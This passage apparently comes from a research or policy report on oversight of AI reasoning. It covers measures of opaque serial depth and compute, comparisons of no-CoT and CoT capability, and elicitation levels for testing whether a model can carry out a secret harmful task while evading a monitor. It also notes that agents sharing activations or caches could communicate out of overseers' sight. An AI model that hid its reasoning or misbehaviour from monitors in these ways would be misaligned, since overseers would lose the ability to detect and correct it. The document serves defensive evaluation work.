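Weighting steps by computation would fix the DeepSeek problem, but the weights are hard to choose. If each step counted in proportion to its computation, widening a model would raise its score even if its chains of dependent steps did not get longer. Ignoring width beyond some minimum would avoid this, but someone would have to justify the minimum.

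The maximum computation of an opaque system covers everything that one or more models do while connected by anything other than readable tokens. In the hypothetical 60-layer model, a forward pass over a million tokens takes about $5 \times 10^{16}$ multiplications, excluding the comparisons in attention. A version that reasoned in vectors for a million steps would do about as many, so this measure barely distinguishes the two models, even though the second would have a million times the depth.

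The measure is more useful for groups of agents. If 1,000 copies of the model exchanged activations, the total would rise to about $5 \times 10^{19}$. Copies that exchanged only text would count as separate systems. Redwood Research notes that agents sharing parts of their caches could communicate in worrying ways with only a small increase in depth. Sheffield and colleagues add that building a good recurrent model may take a lot of research, but connecting several of them afterwards may be easy. They think developers who cannot avoid high opaque serial depth should at least avoid building such groups.

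No-CoT tests come closest to measuring what overseers want to know. Redwood Research suggests using them alongside or instead of depth, with scores from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks. A company would calculate one score with written reasoning and one without, then compare how fast the two rise from one model to the next. Suppose earlier models gained four points without a CoT for every ten they gained with one. A new architecture that gained nine for every ten would stand out, even if the model was also better at everything else.

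The result depends on elicitation, which is testers' effort to bring out a model's full ability. A very different architecture could worsen the elicitation problems described earlier, because testers might not know which methods are fair.

Redwood proposes several levels of elicitation for testing whether a model can hide misbehaviour. The model gets an ordinary task and a secret harmful one, first with a simple instruction to avoid the monitor, then with an optimised prompt, and finally after fine-tuning. The participant who suggested sabotage tests as a condition for internal use thought that training directly against the monitor would eventually be too harsh a test, and that testers should instead apply about as much pressure as the model's real training does. Outsiders would find this hard to check.

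Such tests could also miss a change that builds up slowly. The participant who favoured a commitment on architecture argued that a new design might at first leave no-CoT ability unchanged but make it grow faster from one model to the next. Several generations could pass before the difference became clear, and by then the company might depend too heavily on the design to give it up.
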